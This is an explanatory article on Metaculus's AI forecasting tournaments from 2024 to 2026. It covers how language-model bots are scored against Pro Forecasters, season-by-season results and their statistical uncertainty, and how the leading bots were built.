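# Metaculus's AI forecasting tournaments: language-model bots against Pro Forecasters, 2024 to 2026

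## How the tournaments work and how forecasts are scored

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform whose users assign probabilities to future events and receive a score once the outcome is known. The site also computes a Community Prediction for each question, which is the median of all users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Since July 2024, Metaculus has run a separate series of tournaments for bots, which are programs that use one or more large language models to research a question and submit a probability without human help on that question. Ten Pro Forecasters (Pros), whom Metaculus selects and pays, answer a subset of the same questions, and Metaculus compares their scores with the bots' scores. The Pros have scored higher in all six comparisons so far, although Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put their latest lead at 0.26 points per question, which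 is too small to distinguish from chance.

Metaculus picks its Pro Forecasters for their record on the platform and for a history of explaining their forecasts clearly. In July 2026, it said that every Pro has at least 176 resolved questions and the median Pro has over 900, and it estimated that each has ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the site. It was responding to a critic who had suggested that the Pros were simply the forecasters who had done best recently.

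The series began as AI Benchmarking, with quarterly contests until mid-2025. It now runs in four-month seasons. Metaculus renamed it FutureEval in February 2026, partway through the Spring season. Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026) describes a $50,000 tournament each season, a $1,000 contest called MiniBench every two weeks, and a standing leaderboard of models that all run on the same fixed prompt.

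### Why the questions are live

When Metaculus announced the first four contests in June 2024, it judged that AI forecasting was well below human level but improving, and it wanted to know how fast. It also thought forecasting was a good test of AI in general, because many questions take several steps of reasoning and developers cannot easily train a model on answers that nobody knows yet.

Backtesting a forecasting bot gives results immediately instead of months later. The tester gives questions that have already resolved to a model whose training data supposedly end before the answers came out, then compares its forecasts with the outcomes. But the model may still be exposed to the answers, either because its training included material from after its stated cutoff or because its search tool returns an article written or edited after the event.

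A dispute in September 2024, two months into the first tournament, showed how much this matters. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a bot called FiveThirtyNine that it described as superhuman. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), the developers assumed the underlying model's knowledge ended in October 2023, tested the bot on Metaculus questions from after that date, and reported 87.7% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

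The test compared the bot with the crowd on 177 questions (Metaculus, 2026). It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The bot's raw forecasts scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The bot took a narrow lead, at 0.0934, only after its developers applied Platt scaling, a statistical correction that adjusts a forecaster's probabilities to fit past outcomes. They did not apply the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

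Readers also found signs of a leak when they questioned the model and its answers included an earthquake from November 2023, a month after its supposed cutoff. Astral Codex Ten reports that FiveThirtyNine did substantially worse than the Metaculus average on a set of questions that all came from after November 2023. The headline result did not hold up on new questions, which is reason enough to distrust it, though this doesn't prove that the bot had the answers to the original 177.

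Live questions avoid this problem because their answers do not exist yet and so cannot leak. But a bot could still score very well without reasoning by copying the Community Prediction, which is more accurate than nearly all individual users. Metaculus therefore closed questions to the bots before revealing any Community Prediction, kept the Pros' forecasts private, and favoured questions that did not appear on other sites. A bot with web search can presumably still find a betting-market price where one exists, so preventing copying depends partly on which questions the writers choose.

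### One season, from questions to teams

The Spring 2026 season ran from 7 January to 15 April. Metaculus put 327 questions to the bots and later annulled 30, which left 297 for scoring. A little over half were binary, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026 (it was). About a third were numeric, such as the average US petrol price for April. Bots answer these with a probability distribution instead of one number. The rest were multiple choice.

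A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half. Outside developers entered 111 bots, which submitted forecasts automatically through Metaculus's API. Metaculus added 65 of its own, the Metac Bots, which share one simple prompt and differ mainly in which model they use. Metaculus scored only the forecast each bot had in place when the question closed.

Metaculus drew a total of 100 questions at random from the weekly sets of upcoming bot questions, subject to some spacing, and gave them to the ten Pros in a private tournament. The Pros had three days to forecast each question, and the bots could forecast only during the last hour and a half of that period. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. One question was too ambiguous to resolve, so the comparison covers 99.

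These details have changed since the series began:

| | Q3 2024 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | binary | binary, numeric, multiple choice | binary, numeric, multiple choice |
| Time for bots | 24 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Time for Pros | typically 1 to 3 days | 2 days | 3 days |
| Questions for comparison | about 100 planned | 93 | 99 |
| Prize pool | $30,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

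In 2024 Metaculus turned numeric questions into binary ones, such as whether US GDP growth would exceed 2%, because its interface for full distributions was too awkward for bot makers. It added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025, so earlier and later scores come from somewhat different tests.

Metaculus then chooses a bot team by ranking the bots on the questions the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. With well over a hundred entries, some bots will do well on any given 99 questions by luck. Choosing the team on the questions it shares with the Pros would partly select for that luck and make the team look better than it is. Metaculus likens its method to a qualification tournament, and has used this simple version since the first quarter of 2025. It ranks bots by total score rather than average, so a bot cannot qualify on a few lucky forecasts. The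 Pro team needs no selection because it includes all ten Pros.

Some of the bot-only questions count for less than one. Metaculus gave the example of asking whether mpox would reach each of fifteen countries: if the disease spreads, many answers turn to Yes together, and fifteen questions carry much less information than fifteen unrelated ones. For a group of N logically related questions it proposed a weight for each of

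log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three related questions then get a weight of 0.5 each, so together they count as one and a half questions. Sixty-four questions, one for each team in a basketball championship, would count as about six. The first tournament also used these weights in the comparison with the Pros, but in the later reports every shared question has a weight of 1.

Metaculus combines the forecasts of a team's ten members differently for each question type. On a binary question, the team's forecast is the median of the members' probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so medians of 50%, 30% and 10% become roughly 56%, 33% and 11%. On a numeric question, it averages the members' distributions to form a mixture. A median ignores how far an extreme forecast is from the rest, so one bot with a badly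 wrong 1% does little harm. A mixture includes a share of every member's distribution, so an outlier widens the team's forecast but may also improve it when the outlier is right. Metaculus leaves out any member who missed the question.

### The scores

All of Metaculus's scores start from the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* explains the choice with the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six. If the score were just the probability given to the outcome, an honest forecast of 17% would average 0.72 and a dishonest 5% would average 0.80, so forecasters would gain by exaggerating. Under the log score, the honest forecast averages −0.45 and the 5% forecast −0.54. The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. It also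 penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to the score if the forecast is right but lowers it sharply if the forecast is wrong.

The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. If p is the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome and p₁ to p_N are those of the N others, then

Peer score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ (ln p − ln pᵢ) = 100 × ln(p / GM)

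where GM is the geometric mean of the others' probabilities. Zero is average, and the scores on any question add up to zero across participants. On the main site Metaculus averages this over the life of a question. The tournaments use the spot peer score, which takes the forecasts at one moment, the close. It also decides the money: a bot's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of its total, so twice the score earns four times the prize.

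With only two participants the formula shrinks to the head-to-head score, the one that matters for bots against Pros:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_Pros)

Suppose a bot forecast 12%, the Pros forecast 86%, and the answer was Yes. The bot's score would be 100 × ln(0.12/0.86) = −196.9. If the answer had been No, the bot would have given the actual outcome 88% and the Pros 14%, so the bot would have scored 183.8. One such question moves an average over 99 questions by about two points, more than the 1.25-point gap in Spring 2026.

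Because the score is logarithmic, its average over many questions reflects the geometric mean of the ratios of the bots' probabilities to the Pros'. An average of −20 means a ratio of e^−0.2, or 0.82, so the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. If the Pros gave that outcome 80%, a bot at this ratio would have given it about 65%.

That reading is exact for binary and multiple-choice questions. On a numeric question, p is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value, and the peer score is halved. The August 2026 version of Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* doesn't state the halving, but the limits it lists imply it. Metaculus keeps the curves between 0.01 and about 35, so the maximum without halving would be 100 × ln(35/0.01), or 816, but the highest peer score listed for numeric questions is 408. For binary questions, where forecasts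 run from 0.1% to 99.9%, the listed limit of 691 matches the formula without halving. Metaculus defines the head-to-head score as a spot peer score between two participants, so the halving should apply there too. A −20 on numeric questions would then mean about 33% less density at the true value, and 18% would somewhat understate the gap in a season that mixes question types.

These scores are noisy. Partway through the first tournament, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 40th among the bots but first in the head-to-head comparison with the Pros. This was partly because of a question about a music award, on which the bot gave a 1% chance to an outcome that the median bot put at 62%. The outcome happened and the bot lost 383 points, but the loss did not count in the head-to-head comparison because the Pros had not answered that question. Metaculus therefore reports a 95% confidence interval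 with each season's average. In 2024 it also compared the standard t-test with repeated resampling of the questions and got similar results.

### Unequal conditions

In its July 2026 reply, Metaculus also said it already meets the critic's demand to test people and machines on the same questions, at the same time, under the same rules and with the same information. The questions are the same, but the timing, rules and information are only roughly so.

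The Pros have days to forecast, while the bots have about two hours. The Pros can also read one another's forecasts and argue in the comments, whereas the bots in the bot team forecast independently and Metaculus takes the median of their forecasts. The Pros' ability to confer probably matters more than their extra time, since a program does not need three days to read the news. Pros whom Metaculus asked in 2025 said that learning to work together and borrowing each other's ways of forecasting had helped them more than AI tools had.

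Other differences favour the bots. Their makers may switch to a newer model or rewrite the prompts mid-season. The bots also forecast at the end of the Pros' window, with the latest news, whereas a Pro who answered on the first day has to come back to update. On numeric questions, a program can submit a distribution that a person would struggle to draw with a mouse. Metaculus describes "porcupine" forecasts, which put spikes on the whole numbers and nothing in between. On a question about the number of aircraft deliveries, this raises the score without improving the estimate. When Metaculus notices such a question, it converts it to a discrete type that removes the advantage. The site also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost nothing inside the allowed range, so the worst bot forecasts are not scored, though the interface for people blocks such forecasts too.

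Metaculus writes the questions, chooses the Pros, enters dozens of bots and computes the scores. It also sells the Pros' forecasting to clients, and has supplied monthly forecasts of respiratory disease to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so a win for the Pros is good publicity for that service. In Metaculus's favour, it published its method in September 2024, before the first season's questions had all resolved, and it reported in 2026 that the gap between Pros and bots had nearly vanished, which is against its interest as a seller of human forecasts. But Metaculus still sets the conditions, and between the 2025 and 2026 comparisons it increased the Pros' time from two days to three and cut the bots' from two hours to one and a half. Both changes, if they mattered at all, helped the Pros.

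## July 2024 to June 2025: the Pros stay ahead

The Pro team outscored the bot team in each of the first four quarterly contests. In September 2024, while some questions were still open, Metaculus wrote in *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* that it expected the Pros to win the first contest and the gap to narrow over time. The gap did not narrow in the first year. The bots' score rose slightly in the second contest, then fell in each of the first two quarters of 2025.

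| Quarter | Bots | Shared questions | Head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | 113 (weighted) | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | 96 (weighted) | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |

The question counts for 2024 are sums of weights. In Q4, for example, Metaculus put 122 questions to both the bots and the Pros, and the weights of those questions added up to 96.

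*Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) illustrates the size of the gap with a series of events that each have a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who says either 28% or 72% at random will average a score of about −11.3 against one who always says 50%. So the bot team's errors in Q3 2024 lowered its score about as much as being 22 percentage points off on every one of these events would.

### Where the bots lost points in 2024

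The Q3 bot team overestimated how often things happen. Liptay sorted forecasts into five groups, from lowest to highest, and compared the average forecast in each group with how often the events occurred. A forecaster is well calibrated when the two match. In one of the bots' groups, the average forecast was 29%, but only 12% of the events happened. The Pros came closer, but their highest group averaged 83%, and 72% of those events happened. The bot team's five worst results against the Pros fit the same pattern. In all five, the team forecast between 70% and 75%, the Pros forecast much lower, and the answer was No.

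High forecasts were sometimes more accurate. Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* includes a question on whether China's youth unemployment rate would be above 18.0 for August 2024. The Pros relied on a past seasonal decline and put the probability at 6%, while the bots put it at 62%. The answer was Yes. One of the bots that correctly favored Yes ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. It finished last of the 55 bots that quarter, scoring worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

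A bot maker can correct this kind of bias fairly easily. Liptay suggested an adjustment that would turn a 30% forecast into 20%. Poor discrimination is harder to fix. Discrimination is the difference between a forecaster's average probability on questions that resolve Yes and on questions that resolve No. If a third of questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who answers 33% to every one is perfectly calibrated but has a discrimination of zero. No adjustment to those forecasts would help, because they contain no information about which events will happen. In Q3 the Pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher on the Yes questions than on the No questions, compared with only 21 points higher for the bot team.

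The bots' forecasts on linked questions were also inconsistent. Metaculus asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion on 29 September 2024, whether it would be above $2 trillion, and whether it would fall between the two. The probability of the first outcome (the whole) must equal the sum of the other two (its parts). Across sets of questions like this, the parts added up to 1.24 times the whole for the bot team, so a forecast of 50% for the whole would go with a total of 62% for the parts. The Pros' ratio was 1.02. Most individual bots did considerably worse than the team. This may have the same cause as the calibration error, since a bot that estimates each outcome separately and a little too high will end up with parts that exceed the whole.

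In Q4, poor calibration no longer explained the gap. The bot "team" that quarter was a single bot, pgodzinai, because the selection rule at the time allowed a smaller team if one bot was far enough ahead of the rest. Molly and Liptay (2025), in *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, found that pgodzinai and the Pros were both well calibrated, but pgodzinai's discrimination was 26 percentage points, compared with 44 for the Pros. On questions that resolved Yes, the bot's forecasts were spread almost evenly from low to high and averaged 50%. Its forecasts were also less extreme than the Pros'. The highest fifth averaged 76%, compared with 87% for the Pros, and the lowest fifth averaged 7%, compared with 2%. In both quarters the bots' discrimination was a little under 60% of the Pros', so on this measure the bots had hardly gained on the Pros.

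The bots lacked some basic information. In Q3, Metaculus's GPT-4o bot gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would cease to be the Democratic candidate for US vice president by 1 October. It had not learned from its news search that Walz was already the candidate, so it misread the question. Metaculus concluded at the time that bad information caused more of its own bots' errors than bad reasoning did. It also concluded then that these bots did well on over 90% of questions but made a few catastrophic forecasts.

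Pgodzinai made a similar mistake in Q4, on whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. The Pros knew that Nvidia was worth about $3.6 trillion and forecast 72%. The bot wrote in its comments that Nvidia was worth $1.2 trillion, and it forecast 3%. Nvidia did not finish the year first, so the bot gained 124 points despite its mistake. If Nvidia had finished first, the bot would have lost 318 points. Assuming that this question had full weight, that result would have lowered the quarter's average from −8.9 to about −13.5, below the Q3 score.

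In an outside study, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) ran twelve models on 464 of the 2024 questions, using news summaries from before each outcome. This was backtesting, and some of the models, such as OpenAI's o3, came out after the tournaments. The models were fairly well calibrated on events they considered very unlikely, but overconfident about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1, for example, was almost perfectly calibrated for forecasts up to about 70%, but its accuracy dropped sharply above that.

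Lu also reported that the Pros were far more accurate than o3, but this compared the Pros' median Brier score (0.0225) with o3's average (0.1352). A median doesn't reflect how bad the worst misses are, and those misses make up much of the average Brier score. The Pros' average was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's, although they answered only 157 questions. Because the two averages come from different sets of questions, the study neither confirms nor refutes the Pros' lead.

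The bots still had calibration problems in the first half of 2025. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of its own analyses (2026), reports that a statistical correction to the bots' forecasts from that period improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. These gains are small, which again suggests that most of the bots' disadvantage came from something other than calibration.

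### The "closing the gap" headline

Molly and Liptay subtitled their Q4 report "Bots Are Closing The Gap". The bots' score had risen from −11.3 to −8.9, and the Pros' lead was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.079). Molly and Liptay acknowledged that the improvement was not significant either.

In the comments, readers asked Metaculus to put the size of the difference in the summary instead of the significance test. One had skimmed the summary, seen that the Pros were better "but not with statistical significance", and concluded that the bots were almost as good. After reading more slowly, the same reader pointed out that Metaculus could have got the same result by testing both sides on a single question.

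Even a large gap can fail a significance test when there are too few questions and the scores are this noisy. The Pros' measured lead was 8.9 points, and the data fit a lead of 17.8 points as well as they fit a tie. The evidence that the gap was closing was even weaker. The bots gained 2.4 points between the two quarters, with a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction.

One of the authors replied that the title was "a bit dramatic" and accepted the point about effect size, but still found a score of −8.9 impressive. The author also described the results of both quarters as null, though the Pros' lead in Q3 was significant (p = 0.036).

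In *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, Metaculus went the other way with the headline "Human Pros Crush Bots", based on a score of −17.7. That score differed from Q4's by 8.8 points, again well within the margin of error.

### Why the score fell in 2025

In Q1 2025 the bots did very badly on the new multiple-choice questions. Ben Wilson and John Bash, who wrote the Q1 report, broke the score down by type. Wilson and Bash found an average of −37.5 on 24 multiple-choice questions, compared with −9.8 on 48 binary questions and −8.7 on 20 numeric ones. At −37.5, the bots typically gave the correct option about 31% less probability than the Pros did. Without the multiple-choice questions the quarter's average would have been about −9.5, close to the 2024 scores. (These counts add up to 92 questions, not 96, so the figure is approximate.)

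The new multiple-choice format can account for nearly all of the bots' fall in Q1 but for only about three points of their −20 in Q2. *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) again reported a clear lead for the Pros, and multiple-choice was again the bots' worst question type, at −32.9. But there were only 17 such questions, and without them the average would still have been about −17. The bots also slipped to −14.8 on the 55 binary questions and −23.2 on the 21 numeric ones. Binary questions are the only type that appeared in all four quarters, and the bots' scores on them were −11.3, −8.9, −9.8 and −14.8.

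Software faults may have added to the trouble with the new formats. In Q2 many bots, including Metaculus's own, shared code that misread multiple-choice answers, and Metaculus had to relaunch eight questions. One bot maker said about 30% of individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions, often because the model had listed its percentiles out of order.

Metaculus also suggested that the Pros had improved after a year of practising as a team, which could explain why the bots lost ground on binary questions in Q2. But it published no direct measure of the Pros' progress, such as their score against an unchanged opponent. The Pros' discrimination rose from 36 to 44 points between the two quarters of 2024. The bots' discrimination rose in about the same proportion, though, so a different mix of questions could explain both increases.

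Chance could also have produced the whole decline. The largest change was an 11-point fall between Q4 2024 and Q2 2025, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Metaculus noted that the bots' true score might have been −15 throughout, and −15 lies inside all four intervals. The average of the four scores, weighted by their precision, is also roughly −15, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The first year's results are therefore strong evidence that the Pros were better, but almost no evidence about whether their lead was growing or shrinking.

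A single question could move a quarter's average by several points. One in Q1 asked whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of the Quarterly Cup, a tournament on the main site with 617 participants. The two bots in the Cup ranked 277th and 299th at the time, and the Pros gave them a 0.7% chance. The bots in the benchmark failed to find those rankings and forecast 81%. One of the Cup bots then finished 25th. As with Nvidia, the benchmark bots outscored the Pros without knowing the key fact. If the percentages Metaculus quotes are the two teams' forecasts, the benchmark bots gained 475 points on this question, and without it their average for the quarter would have been about −23 instead of −17.7.

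### Did the bots themselves improve?

The head-to-head score cannot show whether the bots got better, because the Pros may have been improving too. Metaculus therefore looked at its own GPT-4o bot, which it had kept almost unchanged, with one simple prompt all year. The bot ranked 4th of 55 in Q3 2024, 17th of 44 in Q4, 44th of 45 in Q1 2025 and 82nd of 96 in Q2. Its falling rank implies that its rivals improved. Its average score against the other bots also fell, from 1.3 in Q4 to −5.5 in Q1.

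Metaculus listed several problems with this argument:

- Every newcomer starts at zero, in the middle of the leaderboard, so ranks depend partly on how many bots join late and how many weak ones drop out.
- OpenAI made slight changes to GPT-4o during the year.
- Metaculus switched the bot to a different news service after Q3, and in Q1 it adjusted the prompt and had the bot start answering the new question types.

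A second bot, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shows how unreliable ranks can be. It came 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th in the same four contests. Relative to the size of the field, it rose from near the bottom in Q4 2024 to just below the middle in Q2 2025, though an unchanged bot should fall as its rivals improve. One reason may be that Metaculus entered 42 of its own bots in Q2, up from 11 the quarter before, and some of them ran on weaker models.

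*AI Forecasting in 2026* points out that even an unchanged bot's forecasts tend to get worse as its model's training data go out of date. Part of the GPT-4o bot's fall could therefore be its own decline. But ageing data and minor changes seem unlikely to fully explain its drop from near the top to near the bottom within three quarters. Metaculus found "weak evidence" that bots had improved on binary questions. Even if they had, they were not visibly catching up with the Pros on those questions, where the bot team's score was lower in Q2 2025 than in any earlier quarter.

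### Individual Pros against individual bots

In the first two quarters of 2025, Metaculus also ranked individual Pros and bots together on the questions they shared. All ten Pros finished above every bot both times. The best bot in each quarter was one of Metaculus's own, running OpenAI's o1 in Q1 and o3 in Q2. In 2024, Metaculus had instead compared each bot with the Pros' median forecast. The median beat all 34 bots that had answered more than half of the questions in Q3, and all 32 such bots in Q4.

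Metaculus advises against reading much into comparisons of individuals, because with so many bots, some could do well by luck. That makes it more impressive that all ten Pros finished ahead of all 96 bots in Q2. However, Metaculus found that one bot would have come sixth in Q1 on the 48 binary questions alone. The Pros' results were also not independent, because a weaker Pro could move towards the others' forecasts.

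## How the best bots were built, 2024 to 2026

### The one-prompt baseline

Metaculus's own entries, the Metac Bots, use one of the simplest designs in the tournament. Each one searches for news about the question, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, asks its model for a forecast five times, and submits a combination of the answers. Before forecasting on a binary question, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, so the status quo deserves extra weight.

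The prompt includes a line stating that nothing has settled the question yet, because bots sometimes take an old article as evidence that the event has already happened and give a near-certain forecast. In *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, a collection of survey answers from Spring 2026, one developer reported losing 90 points by leaving this line out.

Most other bots add scaffolding, the code around a model that handles search, repeated calls, checks and combining answers. For the first year, bots with scaffolding rarely beat the baseline. The best Metac Bot came 4th of 55 in Q3 2024 running GPT-4o, 6th of 44 in Q4 running o1-preview, 1st of 45 in Q1 2025 running o1, and 2nd of 96 in Q2 running o3. The best Metac Bot with the standard single search came 14th of 134 in Fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in Spring 2026.

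The choice of model made a large difference in that first year. In Q4 2024, Metaculus ran four bots that differed only in their model. The one with o1-preview averaged 6.6 points per question against the other bots, while the one with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged −9.9. After Q1 2025, Wilson and Bash concluded that the model was the most important factor and that prompting and infrastructure helped only marginally. But they noted that most participants had avoided o1 because of its cost. The baseline's first place that quarter therefore shows that a simple bot with an expensive model could beat elaborate bots with cheaper ones, but not how much scaffolding would have added to o1.

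The baseline's later fall looks smaller relative to the size of the field. In Q4 2024, 5 of the 40 outside bots (13%) finished ahead of the best Metac Bot. None of 34 did in Q1 2025, 1 of 54 did in Q2, and 17 of 111 (15%) did in Spring 2026. Outside developers clearly gained on the baseline after mid-2025, but only to about where they had been at the end of 2024.

Metaculus also tried to improve the prompt automatically. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that an optimized prompt for GPT-4.1 beat the original when Metaculus tested both against the Community Prediction. In the live Fall 2025 tournament, the optimized prompt did worse, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the original. But in Spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came 7th of the 65 Metac Bots, ahead of several with newer models.

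### Three winners

Phil Godzin, a software engineer, spent between 15 and 40 hours on pgodzinai, the top bot of Q4 2024. It worked in four steps:

1. A model sorted related questions into groups, and the bot forecast each group together. This kept its answers consistent, for example on whether Biden would sign more than two, three or four executive orders.
2. The bot gathered information from two services, Perplexity and AskNews. It gave Perplexity different instructions for elections, market prices and diseases, and had a model summarize only the relevant AskNews articles.
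3. It ran one prompt eight times, three times on GPT-4o and five times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt explained the scoring rule and warned the model that it tended to be overconfident and that only about 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes.
4. It dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six.

Godzin thought the first step might explain much of the bot's success, and expected to lose that advantage in Q1 2025, when Metaculus introduced question formats that enforce consistency. Pgodzinai still came 7th in Spring 2026.

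Panshul42, the winner in Q2 2025, ran one set of searches for the outside view, meaning how often similar events have happened in the past, and another for the inside view, meaning the details of the case at hand. Three models then produced five final forecasts between them, which the bot combined. Metaculus noted that the bot was open source, so competitors could reuse its parts. The highest-placed open-source bot in both Fall 2025 and Spring 2026, nostreambot, borrowed Panshul42's method of drawing a smooth curve through a handful of estimated percentiles on numeric questions.

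GreeneiBot2, the Spring 2026 winner, did more kinds of research, all in parallel. According to its maker, it used AskNews for news and longer reports, two Perplexity models, and GPT-5's web search. It also took screenshots of the web pages that would settle the question and had GPT-5 or a browsing tool read them. It then forecast several times, combined the results, and checked them against Metaculus's rules before submitting. Metaculus relayed this description but didn't attribute the bot's win to any part of it.

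That caution is sensible, because many bots that finished far lower also used several sources and repeated runs. The winner, GreeneiBot2, also had a small margin. The top ten bots in Spring 2026 averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so GreeneiBot2 may not have been the most accurate of them.

Reliability also helped. GreeneiBot2 answered 288 of the 297 questions, whereas futuresearch answered only 51 and came 41st, though its average score would have put it in the top five. Nostreambot's maker estimated that the bot lost about 150 points by missing ten questions and 80 by mixing up units once. Small developers have done well, perhaps because avoiding such mistakes matters so much. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in Spring 2026.

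### What scaffolding was worth

The clearest early sign that scaffolding could matter was that twsummerbot outscored the Metac Bot running the same model. Luck could explain some of that lead, since twsummerbot was one bot in a large field and observers noticed it because it had done well.

The evidence that scaffolding helps was stronger in Fall 2025. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the top five scaffolded bots beat the baseline on the same model, GPT-5, by between 5 and 11 points per question. Scores of the best models on the fixed prompt were rising by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was worth about nine months of model progress. Dividing each bot's lead by that monthly rate gives a range from about five and a half months for the smallest lead to twelve for the largest.

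This estimate is probably too high for a typical well-built bot, because Metaculus took the five most successful entries from a field of 134, and some of them were also lucky. But it may be out of date. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* noted that the estimate was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too low. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put general-purpose models about six months behind specialized forecasting systems in November. However, models such as ChatGPT and Claude can now run their own searches, so this comparison differs from one between a scaffolded bot and a Metac Bot.

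In its report on the Fall 2025 survey of bot makers, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses a frontier model. By then, 34 of the 39 respondents did. Part of this larger difference would appear even if scaffolding were no more useful than before, because the model can't explain much of the gap between bots when nearly all of them run on similar ones.

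In Spring 2026, some of the top bots' lead over Metaculus's own baseline bots, the Metac Bots, may have come from newer models. Metaculus kept its bots unchanged all season, while other makers could upgrade theirs. Nine of the ten highest-scoring survey respondents used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts, but none of the twelve best Metac Bots did. Newer models didn't always score higher, though. Among the Metac Bots, GPT-5.1 outscored GPT-5.2 at the high reasoning setting, but GPT-5.2 scored higher at the standard one.

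### Search and reasoning effort

No search provider has been consistently better than the others. Metaculus compared them in Q1, Q2 and Fall 2025 by giving the same model different sources, and a different provider won each time, never by a statistically significant margin. In Spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots on DeepSeek-R1 with different search set-ups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with an average score of 3.47, just ahead of AskNews with 3.23.

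These tests can't detect even quite large differences. One of the eleven bots did no research, yet its confidence interval overlapped with that of AskNews. Search almost certainly helps, however. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a live test of another system, AIA Forecaster, in which removing search multiplied the Brier score by 3.6. *TimeSeek*, a study of ten models forecasting prediction-market questions, found that web search improved every model's overall score but made forecasts worse in 12% of the combinations of model and time before the market closed.

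The evidence for using several sources is weaker than Metaculus's advice suggests. In Fall 2025, prize winners used an average of 1.75 sources and other respondents 1.00, and the number of sources correlated with total score at 0.42. A second source could plausibly catch some of what the first missed, such as Nvidia's market value, which pgodzinai's search failed to find in 2024. But makers who connect more services have probably also put more work into the rest of the bot, which may explain some of the correlation.

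Web scraping, where a bot opens and reads web pages directly, had a correlation of 0.33 with average score in the Spring 2026 survey. It may work better than news summaries because many questions depend on the latest figure in an official table. One maker in *Strategy advice* traced many of their bot's errors to missing the latest relevant value. In a separate test of search methods in Fall 2025, a Metac Bot that could decide for itself what to search for next came 10th and the best ordinary Metac Bot came 14th, a small difference in a field of 134.

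Metaculus has better evidence on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In Spring 2026 it ran eight pairs of Metac Bots in which the two bots differed only in this setting, and the bot with the higher setting won in all eight. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. The pairs answered the same questions, so they were not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

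The gain varied by model. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 at the high setting and 4.6 at the standard one, a gain of nearly seven points, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 2.7 points and GPT-5.2 gained 2.2. The high setting raised GPT-5.1's score about as much as all the scaffolding raised the scores of some of the top Fall 2025 bots, although the scores were earned against different sets of rivals.

### Combining forecasts

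A bot can run its own model several times and combine the answers, or someone can combine the forecasts of different bots. Both work by cancelling errors, and both work better when the errors are unrelated. If n forecasts have errors of the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average forecast's error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Some makers mix models from different companies because averaging forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. If five runs of one model read the same news summary and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them lowers the variance by only 16%, and even a thousand runs would lower it by no more than 20%. With a correlation of 0.5, five runs would lower it by 40%. Nostreambot's maker included xAI's Grok because its errors differed from those of the other models. In *TimeSeek*, the best pair of models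 cut the overall loss by 40%.

Makers now routinely have their bots forecast each question several times and combine the results. In Fall 2025, 86% of the winners who answered the survey did this, and several makers said that cutting the number of runs to save money had hurt their bots' performance. In the Spring 2026 survey, bots that combined forecasts scored slightly lower (a correlation of −0.19), and using more than one model had almost no relationship with score (−0.10). Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. If most makers still combined forecasts in Spring, the group that didn't was too small for a reliable comparison.

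Combining different bots helps only if the added bots are good enough, and taking the median does not protect a team whose members are mostly weak. In Q4 2024, adding any other bot to pgodzinai lowered the team's score on the bot-only questions. In Spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Teams of four did best, but the differences between these small teams could be due to chance. Beyond ten bots, the score fell until it levelled off at around fifty. The pattern was similar in Summer 2026, when, as Wilson reported, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

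### Adjusting the final forecast

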